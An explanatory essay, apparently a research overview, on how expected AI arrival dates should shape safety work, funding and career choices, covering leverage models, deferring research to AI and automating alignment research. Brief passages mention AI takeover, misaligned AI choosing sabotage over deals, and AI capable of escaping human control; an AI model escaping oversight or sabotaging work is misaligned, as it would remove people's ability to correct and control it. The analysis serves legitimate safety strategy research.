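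For example, work that adds 0.2 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance of success by 5 percentage points, a 90% chance by 1.7 points and a 2% chance by 0.4 points. Someone who expects a 50% chance of success if AI comes early and 90% if it comes late therefore has three times as much leverage in the early case. Someone who expects 2% if it comes early and 50% if it comes late has more than eleven times as much leverage in the late case.

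In the model, a modest difference in risk may also have little effect on leverage. One published set of guesses puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and 45% if it arrives after 2060. Leverage is almost identical in the two cases because both figures are close to 50%. To justify focusing on early arrival, people therefore need a view about how dangerous each case is and whether the same work would shift the odds equally in both, not just about which is more dangerous.

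### Reasons to plan for late arrival

More time allows money, skills and knowledge to accumulate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. This movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, supplies many of the people who work on AI risk and much of their funding. At those growth rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years and between about six and 55 times as large after 18. Many people in the field are also young and will have more influence later in their careers. The opposite is true of those who already hold senior positions.

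Growth doesn't necessarily increase an individual's leverage. If a researcher becomes twice as productive while the field grows fivefold, and each doubling of total effort adds the same benefit, her leverage falls by 60%. Movements can also die out, drift from their original values or lose their money. Taylor and MacAskill accept this but think it just means using a lower growth rate.

Late arrival would also give researchers time to understand the problem better. They have analysed some plausible threats in depth only in the last few years, including AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence to AI systems. Another decade or two of research might produce much better ways to deal with them. But researchers also need to know what transformative AI will look like. They know less about that today if it is 20 years away than if it is two, so some of the extra time would only make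 up for the difference.

Taylor and MacAskill expect takeoff to be slower if AI arrives later, which would give institutions more warning and more help from AI systems that people still control. Their first reason is that AI can improve through better software, better chip designs and more chip production, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated earlier. Their second is that if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

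However, AI might arrive more abruptly if it comes late, with fewer accidents beforehand to warn people. The longer it takes, the more computing hardware the world will have, so a new insight could suddenly make a huge stock of chips far more useful. Taylor and MacAskill's account seems more likely if progress continues by steady improvement, and the hardware account if the present approach stalls and something quite different replaces it.

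Delaney finds the case for focusing on early arrival a little stronger overall and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's distribution over arrival dates. In Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, that was around the beginning of 2029. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all arrival dates. He also thinks people should specialise, with staff at leading AI companies focusing more on very early arrival and high-school students more on later arrival, even if they agree on every probability.

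### Levin's example of a master's degree

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin applies this reasoning to a career decision. He imagines someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective per year from January 2029 until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their CV would matter more.

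Suppose someone choosing between a degree and going straight into work assumes that transformative AI will arrive at its median date, the end of 2033. Going straight into work gives them seven years before then, and taking the degree gives them the equivalent of seven, from five years at 1.4 times the impact. Levin finds that the degree comes out barely ahead if they use the full distribution of arrival dates instead of the median.

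He then argues that the arrival date is the wrong thing to measure. People will make the most important decisions about AI over many years, some before each technical milestone and some after it, and have probably made a few already. Levin therefore asks what share of decision importance falls in each period. He takes rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and multiplies them by weights for leverage:

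| Period | Decision importance | Leverage weight | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then. On decision importance alone, going straight into work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the leverage weights, going straight into work scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and the degree still scores 63. Levin therefore concludes that it's better to start work immediately, even if you're less effective.

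Levin says the weights could be totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024. But his conclusion would still hold with a weight far below 3, because going straight into work is better whenever the weight on the period before 2029 exceeds 1.2. With a weight of 3, the degree would have to double the person's impact to break even.

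Even without leverage weights, the degree's advantage disappears if just three percentage points of decision importance move from the period after 2036 to the period before 2029. Greenblatt's figures go with a forecast of a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. They predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led several forecasters to expect automation sooner.

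The table divides decision importance by when decisions are made, but Levin's reasons for the weights concern when AI arrives. A decision made in 2028 counts as early even if AI doesn't arrive until 2035, in which case it may not deserve triple weight. If only half of the importance before 2029 deserves triple weight, the average weight for that period is 2, which still favours going straight into work.

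Levin is on leave from his own master's degree and says he probably won't go back, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. He thinks the degree is a fairly flexible investment, because it remains useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. By his reasoning, research aimed specifically at late arrival is less worthwhile, because it is less neglected and researchers have to guess at circumstances that may look nothing like the present. He is also unsure whether the field's current division of effort is far from the one in the table.

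### Takeover risk and the quality of the future

Levin gives each period a single leverage weight, while Taylor and MacAskill split leverage into two parts, one of which can rise while the other falls. Takeover impact comes from improving the long-term future by reducing the risk that AI takes over. Trajectory impact comes from making that future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing a coup.

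The newsletter version of the note, *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding AI takeover and *K* the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale from 0 (the future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). If an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, then for a given arrival date it adds

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

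Takeover impact is the value an action adds by raising the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and trajectory impact is the value it adds by improving the future if takeover is avoided. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% and the value of the future without takeover is 0.2. Raising the chance to 71% adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, while raising the value to 0.21 adds 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. Reducing takeover risk by a percentage point is therefore worth less when the future that follows is likely to be poor. Many arguments for focusing on early arrival omit this because they consider only how much risk people could remove.

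Taylor and MacAskill compare three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies is very likely the first to do this. Progress afterwards is fast and comes mainly from software. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted much AI, and there are no binding international agreements on AI. By 2035, AI at least as good as today's has had a decade to spread, and there is a substantial chance that China is ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI is probably a deep part of the economy, and takeoff is probably slower.

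Each author estimates the value of the future in each scenario, assuming no AI takeover. To do this, they guess the chance that humanity clears each of four hurdles, given that it has cleared the previous ones.

| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources does not happen | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
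| No other global catastrophe, such as a great-power war | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can trade with people who have other values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

The last row is the product of the four above it. (Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order of the scenarios.) MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he is stricter about which values are good enough. Only the ratios matter for choosing between arrival dates, and both authors put 2035 first.

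Their estimates for the first hurdle show why the middle scenario does best. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. She puts the risk of a coup at 22% in that case, because takeoff would be fast and the world unprepared. By 2035 those figures fall to 55% and 10%. But China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 10% in 2027 to 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains one. Later arrival therefore lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Late arrival would look much better than these estimates suggest to anyone who thinks Chinese dominance is no more likely to concentrate power than American dominance.

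Taylor's value for 2035 is 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times her value for 2027, and MacAskill's is 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 times. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points, using Taylor's values, or 1.5 points, using MacAskill's.

Those ratios don't include probability. Assuming the possible risk reduction is the same in both scenarios, the 2027 scenario still deserves more effort if it is more than 1.29 to 1.54 times as likely as the 2035 one. For anyone who agrees with the AI Futures Project that an automated AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the difference in probability would outweigh the difference in value.

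Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers. They first expected later arrival to mean a better future, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds after thinking about China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They do defend the structure of multiplying any reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future it would protect.

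They are right to be cautious, because most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the third and fourth hurdles, and Taylor calls her figures for those "illegible guesses". If each of these hurdles were as hard in 2027 as in 2035, the extra risk reduction needed to justify focusing on 2027 would fall from 29% to about 4% on her figures, and from 54% to about 6% on MacAskill's.

### Different advice for workers and funders

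How much takeover risk someone could remove depends on what they have to offer. Taylor and MacAskill think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately may well meet the 29–54% threshold. If automation comes in 2027, there will be too few such people and no time to train more. They say work on takeover risk has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, and direct work matters most at the early end of that range.

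Funders have more leverage if AI comes late. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, but over a decade a funder can support new organisations and help train researchers. A slower takeoff might also bring a long period in which people can use controlled AI systems of roughly human ability. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can pay for as many copies as the budget allows, without having to recruit people.

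For work on the quality of the future, they tentatively recommend planning for AI that arrives more than ten years from now. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later, so work to improve what happens afterward is less likely to be wasted. However, current AI systems learn a great deal about human values from human text, and a later approach to AI might be harder to make safe. It's also unclear whether the future would be easier to improve if AI came later. People would have more resources and understand the problem better, but those who now have friends and colleagues at the leading companies might have little access to a project run by the US government or a Chinese company.

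The money coming from Anthropic makes the advice to funders more urgent. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the price of the November share offering. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". According to an estimate from earlier in 2026, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If full automation comes in 2027, much of this money will arrive too late to help before it happens.

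A small donor with cash in hand has more leverage before the large fortunes become available, so not every donor should necessarily wait. Such a donor is in much the same position as a researcher who can start immediately. Suppose a charity expects $1.1 million this year and $10 million next year, once the new donors can give. An extra $100,000 would increase its budget by 9% now but by only 1% next year, and giving it now could help the charity hire the people it needs to spend the larger sum well.

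## Which research must be done early and which can wait

A donor can save money until a better opportunity comes along, but researchers can't save this year's labour. They have to choose what to do with it now. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked which kinds of work are worth more early and which are worth more late. (An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster.)

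His main reason for waiting is nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that a different part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known more and wasted less effort. Other things being equal, an hour of work on a risk is therefore worth more the later it is done.

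Some work is worth more if it is done early because its benefits have longer to build up. Ord's first example is course setting, which means finding out whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists, it loses less by switching sooner. Self-improvement, such as earning a degree or making an organisation run better, is also worth more when there are more years left to use it. Movement building benefits from an early start too, because growth compounds. Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

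Ord guessed that research on specific risks done in 2014 might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable. He recommended about a decade of mostly movement building, training and course setting, followed by research on specific risks. He allowed for some early research, mainly because it would help with that other work, for instance by showing whether a risk was credible or by giving the subject academic standing.

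That advice assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts that Ord cites, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The decade his advice covered is now over, and the same reasoning leads to different advice for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. At 20% growth a year, one recruit becomes about 95 people after 25 years but only 1.7 after three. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, since researchers can now study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 could accept Ord's whole argument and still spend all their time on direct research.

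Ord's paper also left out uncertainty about the date. Since preparation for early arrival is more neglected, that uncertainty favours some direct research straight away. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. It compares the value *v* of a little extra work on the problem of AI that arrives soon (*S*, within 20 years) with the same amount of work on AI that arrives later (*L*, in 20 to 70 years):

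*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work on it will be, given nearsightedness, and *r* is the total resources it will receive before people need a solution. A few of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely. In a second model, work today attracts more work later, and only the probabilities and the amount of past work matter. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours work on late arrival.

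The estimates varied widely (those for the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30), and Cotton-Barratt didn't take the results at face value. The probability of early arrival is the input that has changed most since then. His first period ends in 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the 50 years afterwards would replace his ratio of 0.22 with 1. If the other estimates still held, the two models would give 15 and 3, and both results would favour work on early arrival.

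### Serial depth

Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth, which is how much of a project consists of steps that must follow one another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If those steps take *S* years, and there are also *W* person-years of work that *N* people can share out among themselves, the total time is

*T* = *S* + *W*/*N*

Suppose a research problem has 10 years of serial steps and 990 person-years of work that can be divided among researchers. A field of 99 researchers needs 10 + 990/99 = 20 years to solve it. A field with a hundred times as many researchers needs 10 + 990/9,900 = 10.1 years, which is still slightly more than half the time.

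Suppose the increase comes in year 5 and people need the answer by year 12. If nobody starts until year 5, the work finishes in year 15, three years too late. If a small group completes five years of serial steps beforehand, the work finishes just after year 10, and the other 990 person-years can wait. Serial depth is therefore a reason for a few people to start the first steps early, but not for a field to move the whole project forward.

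AI systems may also work faster than people, which would shorten the serial part. If each step took a tenth of the time, the whole problem would take about a year, and waiting until year 5 would do no harm. Speed helps much less when a step depends on a slow experiment or on people absorbing an idea.

People disagree about how much of alignment research must be done in sequence. In a pessimistic toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide 900 of these among themselves, but the other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and nobody can shorten a chain. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer guarantees failure, even if it also gets all 900 years of divisible work finished. The chains represent conceptual progress, which in mathematics and physics has sometimes had to wait for a new generation who learned a flawed framework and were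 young enough to replace it. Adding researchers may not speed this up much, because the most talented newcomers tend to start their own research directions instead of finishing someone else's.

The 25 years are an assumption, and the historical examples come from subjects where the work is unusually serial. Engineering goes much faster with more people, as in wartime. People usually reply that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Ord was less sure about serial depth than about any of his other factors, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. AI's recent success with long-standing mathematical problems is also some evidence that deep theoretical work needn't take decades, but those problems were already stated exactly, and much of the conceptual work on alignment is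 working out what to ask.

### The case for deferring most questions

A 2026 memo, *Which questions can't we punt?*, takes the argument from nearsightedness much further, though only for strategic research. It shares some authors with Forethought's essay on the first type of transformative AI.

AI strategy has far more open questions than people to study them, so anyone who takes up one question neglects another.

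The next premise is that AI and growing human interest will eventually increase research capacity a hundredfold, which marks the end of the early period. If the value of an extra hour of research is inversely proportional to the total hours that people and AI systems put in, research that only becomes useful after that point is worth about a hundredth as much as it seems.

The argument also holds only if the extra capacity arrives before the decisions that depend on it. The memo assumes that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding large ones. People who face decisions about extremely advanced AI will then have somewhat less advanced AI to advise them, and they will see the problem better because they are closer to it. This premise is the most open to doubt. It fails in a very fast takeoff, and it could fail in a slower one if AI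 learns to do strategy late.

If all the premises hold, strategic researchers should work on decisions that people will face before the help arrives, or on making that help come sooner and work better. Many people choose a topic because it is important and few others study it. For later-stage topics, the memo recommends reversing this presumption and postponing a question unless someone can give a reason to answer it now.

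The memo still recommends research on what the early period will be like, including which capabilities will come first, how concentrated the AI industry will become and which institutions will fall behind. It also recommends studying early dangers, such as misaligned AI short of superintelligence, or checks and balances that stop working once AI does much of the work of government, and looking for early choices that are hard to reverse. But it expresses scepticism about planning backwards from the far future, and suggests looking no further ahead than roughly when the world economy has grown a hundredfold.

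Most topics divide into a part for now and a part for later:

| Topic | Worth studying now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for weaker AI systems; what jobs legal systems do at present | Legal regimes for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| AI safety | Misalignment before superintelligence; how to build systems safe enough to trust with harder problems | How governments could align or deploy a superintelligence that appears in a world like today's |
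| Coups | Near-term coups and other concentrations of power; coalitions against later ones | Direct defences against coups that only strong AI makes possible |
| Space | Basic concepts and a little scoping | How to share out galaxies and enforce the division |
| Deals with AI systems | When AI systems capable of making deals will appear | Which exact preferences would lead a misaligned AI to choose a deal over sabotage |
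| AI welfare | Which systems might matter morally, and when; cheap precautions; choices that may stick | How companies should respond to each kind of report an AI makes about itself |
| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other) | Conceptual foundations; cases that could matter early | Detailed arguments about particular trades |

The memo also keeps some foundational questions among the early research, even though they won't matter for years. One is how beings of vastly different mental capacity could live together on healthy terms. It is an exception because an answer might need new theory and a long series of steps that can't be done in parallel. Another reason to work on foundations early is that AI may learn to do strategic research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones, so good concepts from people today could improve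 a great deal of later AI work. But this work is slow and its quality is hard to judge, so researchers could easily spend the whole early period on it and get nowhere.

### A discount instead of a filter

Ord has replied to the memo. He thinks its argument would work if people could tell which topics will get a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the results, but they can't. Let *q* be the chance that this happens for a given topic, so that today's contribution turns out to be worth a hundredth of what it would otherwise have been. Suppose that if it doesn't happen, AI makes no appreciable difference. As a fraction of its value in a world where no AI help is coming, working on the topic now is worth

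(1 − *q*) + *q*/100

If the chance *q* that AI makes the work redundant is 50%, this comes to 50.5%, or about half the work's original value. If *q* is 90%, it comes to 10.9%, or about a tenth. Halving a project's value often won't change anyone's plans, because it isn't rare for the best project in one area to be more than twice as good as the best project in another. Ord concludes that the chance that AI will do the work later should be one factor in choosing a topic, but shouldn't rule topics out.

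Ord applies the same reasoning to a whole field. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of work on a topic adds the same benefit. The value of one more hour is then inversely proportional to the hours already spent, and the field does best when one more hour is worth the same on every topic. Equally important topics should therefore get effort in proportion to 1 − *q* (ignoring the small second term). If 160 researchers are divided among three such topics, for which *q* is 0%, 50% and 90%, the topics should get 100, 50 and 10 researchers respectively. The memo recommends a quick first-pass answer to most deferred questions, in case it is wrong about what can wait. Ord's arithmetic implies quite a bit more work than that, especially on topics that are more important or easier to make progress on.

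Ord's all-or-nothing assumption probably has little effect on his conclusion, though he says it may have some. If a topic is equally likely to get the same amount of work as now, ten times as much or a hundred times as much, today's contribution keeps (1 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3 = 37% of its value, and nine-tenths of that comes from the case with no extra work. So the chance that no help arrives in time matters far more than how much arrives if it does.

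Ord gives several ways in which AI help with this research could fail to arrive in time. The intelligence explosion might take place inside a company that doesn't use its AI for such research, and outsiders might lack access to the tools. AI might become excellent at engineering long before it is any good at philosophy. Or people might need the answer earlier than they expected, for example because a new idea has to circulate for a while before governments will act on it.

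Cotton-Barratt, defending the memo, accepts the arithmetic but not the framing. Work on a deferrable topic matters only in worlds where AI help doesn't come in time, so he thinks researchers should picture those worlds and ask how much they could achieve there. He expects such worlds to go worse, but is unsure whether an extra researcher would make more or less difference in them. If a researcher would make three times as much difference there, a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant would be worth 1.5 times its original value instead of half. He adds that people may be able to make AI help arrive in time where it otherwise wouldn't, which could be worth more than research on any single topic.

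They also disagree about how high *q* can go. Ord finds it hard to get *q* above 90% for most important topics, whereas Cotton-Barratt thinks it is easy for some. He suggests that people before the Industrial Revolution might reasonably have predicted far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon. He also thinks that tools for strategic thinking are obvious things to build, and that people will want them before the most radical changes arrive.

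In his reply, Ord agrees that considering only the worlds without help is technically correct. He thinks this is easy to do within a project, by writing for readers who have no advanced AI advice, but harder when choosing between projects. He also agrees that trying to change whether help arrives could be important. But he still doubts that many topics get past 90%, and suspects that Cotton-Barratt starts from a default picture in which help arrives on time. Cotton-Barratt says much the same about himself and thinks that picture deserves its special status, but he would commit only part of the field's effort to it.

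Raising the figure from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining value from 10.9% to 2.0%. Which figure is reasonable depends on the topic. It is hard to imagine people dividing up galaxies before they have had a great deal of AI advice, so 99% seems reasonable there. Ord's doubts look stronger for decisions that come up during an intelligence explosion, because METR's evidence of a speed-up concerns well-specified tasks, which don't include strategy.

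### Whether today's understanding keeps its value

All of these calculations treat human and AI research as interchangeable. A 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, calls this the additive model and contrasts it with a multiplicative model, in which AI systems do most of the research while human experts direct and judge it, as a professor supervises graduate students. In that model, progress depends on how well the experts understand the subject.

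If *H* is the human contribution and *A* the AI contribution, total progress is *H* + *A* in the additive model and *H* × *A* in the multiplicative model. If *H* = 5 and *A* = 100, another unit of human understanding raises total progress by about 1% in the additive model (from 105 to 106) and by 20% in the multiplicative model (from 500 to 600).

Ord's discount depends heavily on the choice of model. With logarithmic returns, the benefit in the multiplicative model is log(*H* × *A*), which equals log *H* + log *A*. A 20% gain in human understanding therefore adds the same benefit whether AI labour is scarce or abundant. In the additive model, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in AI research would make today's contribution almost worthless.

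Even in the multiplicative model, someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem during crunch time might prepare better by working on scalable oversight than by studying the problem. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Studying the problem now would make them a better supervisor, but one reply to the post favours oversight. It argues that a shortage of expert supervisors won't last long compared with the danger of using the most powerful models at all, and that better oversight would help with everyone's problem at once.

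The post's author objects that nobody can measure a given model's chance of causing a catastrophe, and that learning to do so would take the basic research that the reply puts second. The answer is that a company's safety team can still judge whether it is equally worried about two plans for using AI. That seems good enough for choosing between plans, but the team could be equally unworried about two plans that are both dangerous.

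Each model is probably right about some research. The additive model seems more accurate for failures that benchmarks measure well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that starting from human experts' ideas didn't improve the results of AI researchers. When there is no benchmark, somebody has to judge the work. One participant in the 2025 discussion could get value from language models only on questions they could almost answer already, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one. Language models have improved a lot since then, so their wrong answers may now be fewer or more convincing.

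The multiplicative model also doesn't imply that people should acquire their understanding now. If becoming a good supervisor takes two years, someone who knew the date of crunch time could start two years before it. But nobody knows the date, and according to the forecasts from November 2026, those two years may already have begun.

### Applying the discount to alignment research

People sometimes give a research topic lower priority because they expect AI to help with it later. A common example is research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, for instance from conflict between powerful AI systems. They argue that if alignment goes well, aligned AI can do this research, and if alignment goes badly, nobody will have much influence over the future. They conclude that human research on s-risks makes little difference compared with alignment research.

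Anthony DiGiovanni replies, in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, that we should discount the value of alignment research for the same reason. When he wrote, OpenAI's alignment team mainly planned to hand alignment work over to AI systems, including arguably the hardest parts, and Anthropic partly planned to do the same. If AI systems can do this work, they will make a lot of human alignment research redundant.

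His reply relies on two claims that he finds plausible and says many alignment researchers seem to accept. The first is that aligning models on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies will do it anyway to make their products useful. The second is that researchers could get help with harder tasks from models that only make predictions and don't act as agents, which would pose little risk of a takeover. The second claim looks weaker now that companies use agents for research. Without it, handing over alignment research is riskier, and the discount should be smaller.

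People still have good reasons to do some alignment research themselves, but DiGiovanni points out that these reasons also apply to research on s-risks. People need practice in a subject to recognise good work by AI systems and to produce examples for training them. Doing the research also shows how hard the problem is, which helps people decide whether to push for companies not to deploy some kinds of AI at all. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, early mistakes may carry through to later generations. Similarly, an AI system's tendency to get into destructive conflicts could depend on its early development.

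Alignment does differ in that some of the research must be done before any question is left to AI systems, because leaving questions to them isn't safe until people have reason to trust them. But this applies only to the research that establishes trust. Aligning far more capable systems comes afterwards, and the memo consistently postpones much of that work along with space governance.

Ord's arithmetic gives a fair way to compare the two topics. If a piece of alignment research has a 60% chance of being redundant and a piece of s-risk research has a 90% chance, the alignment research keeps about four times as much of its value. Someone who thought the s-risk research was five times as valuable to begin with should still choose it. DiGiovanni expects alignment work to be more likely to make a difference, but thinks people exaggerate the gap.

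### Problems suited to handing over

Research on a topic is more likely to become redundant if AI can do it well, and above all if people can tell good results from bad. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects research that people can check by experiment or formal methods to be the easiest to hand over to AI, and conceptual research to be the hardest. Companies have a commercial interest in solving the evaluation problem, because it slows down other kinds of automation too. Carlsmith is only partly reassured by this, since mistakes in other fields may matter less and the solution could come too late in an intelligence explosion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls work that is hard to supervise "fuzzy tasks", and treats it as the main obstacle to a plan that starts with experiments and ends with AI systems in charge of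 the research.

A field can go wrong on such tasks without any sabotage. A few years ago, many researchers took up mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Explaining 40–60% of some behaviour looked like impressive progress, but the parts that matter for safety may only show up when a method explains 99% or more. The field changed direction partly because other researchers pushed back. If many AI systems did research using the same poor measure of success, they could produce far more of this work than anyone could read and criticise.

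Research is also easier to hand over to AI if its parts are short and if they can be done in parallel, since it is easy to run more copies of an AI system. Any number of people can build training environments for AI at the same time, for example, but each environment may take weeks, so AI will help with this work later than with tasks that take an afternoon. Control of the AI labour also matters, because companies will probably decide what most of the first automated researchers work on, and a promising theory that looks obscure to them may get no help. Outsiders therefore have a reason to work on such a theory themselves or to find a version of it that companies would recognise as useful.

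In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) sees little need to hurry the automation of alignment experiments, because it takes nearly the same abilities as automating the rest of AI research, and companies are already working on those abilities. He expects good advice about what to measure to be scarce. Designing a measure of alignment is conceptual work, and it becomes more useful as experiments get cheaper, as the multiplicative model would predict. He also recommends building benchmarks for conceptual research itself, so that later AI systems have something to aim at. He considers this safer than trying to automate conceptual research directly, because the benchmarks would still be useful if that turned out to be too hard for now. A third kind of work is making particular AI systems more aligned, for example by checking training data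 and supervising models during training. AI labour could do much of this if people designed the arrangements for it.

A reply in the discussion of the multiplicative model sorts the work to do before crunch time in a similar way. It recommends working on whatever makes AI help safe and useful, and on problems that AI won't speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual questions. It also recommends looking for problems that a few years of effort could make easier for AI to speed up. Its example is the theoretical programme of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. If a theory can turn a vague question about what a system is thinking into a precise mathematical one, many AI systems could work on it and people could check the answers. Such a project is unusually well suited to early effort, because the later abundance of AI labour makes it more valuable.

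Some questions may stay with people however capable AI becomes. In 2018, MacAskill imagined a "long reflection" in which humanity might spend 10,000 years working out what it values, whereas some people now think AI could shorten this to months. Stefan Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, argues that AI can speed up learning but not changes in what people care about. If an AI system tells a man bent on revenge that he would give up the idea after enough thought, he still wants revenge. He would have to do the thinking himself, and that takes about as long as it always has. (Torges allows an exception if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who grasps them.)

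People don't necessarily need to start the long reflection now. If AI can't do it for them, it will take roughly as long after the transition as before, and they may be richer and better informed by then. It becomes urgent only if somebody is about to make a permanent choice on everyone's behalf. The early work is to identify such choices and find out how to keep them open, which is much closer to the questions the memo keeps than to the ones it postpones.

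## Whether AI systems will do the safety research in time

Leaving a question to later AI systems works only if they answer it before people need the answer. For much of safety research, they would have to do so during crunch time, before superintelligence arrives. The leading AI companies plan to rely on AI systems' help with this research to make their most powerful systems safe.

Cotra described a broader version of the plan in October 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Once AI automates AI research, companies would move a large part of their AI labour from making AI smarter to dealing with the dangers. That labour would go to alignment research, biodefence, cyberdefence, adapting political institutions and improving how people make decisions together. Cotra thought companies might have a year or less to do this.

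Many people who worry about AI dismiss the plan to use AI for safety research because it relies on the source of the problem to fix it. Cotra replies that people have often used a new technology against the dangers it created. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, for example, but police use cars too. She accepts that AI is a harder case, since cars didn't speed up every other technology at the same time. But she argues that an early system would help people control and align the next generation, which would help with the one after that, so nobody would have to trust the early system to align a superintelligence.

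Carlsmith gives a more formal argument for this route. He uses the term "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product") for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. And if people could eventually align a superintelligence on their own, they could also do it with expert AI help. So this route works whenever the human-only route does, and it may also work where people alone would fail.

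Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of expert alignment research, so somebody will probably have systems good enough to do that research before humans lose control. But they might have those systems for two years before then, or for only two weeks. People would also have to be able to tell good research from bad, and companies would have to assign enough labour to it.

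### What people need to prepare beforehand

AI labour can't do much to speed up steps that take a fixed amount of calendar time, so Cotra recommends spending the period before crunch time on work with long lead times. For example, an AI system might design a better protective mask in an afternoon, but factories would still need months to make enough of them.

People also need to notice that crunch time has begun. Cotra wants companies to report their best internal benchmark scores every three months. They now publish scores when they release a model, but they may have already been using it for their own research for a while. She also wants to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, because progress can't become extremely fast while people still have to approve everything.

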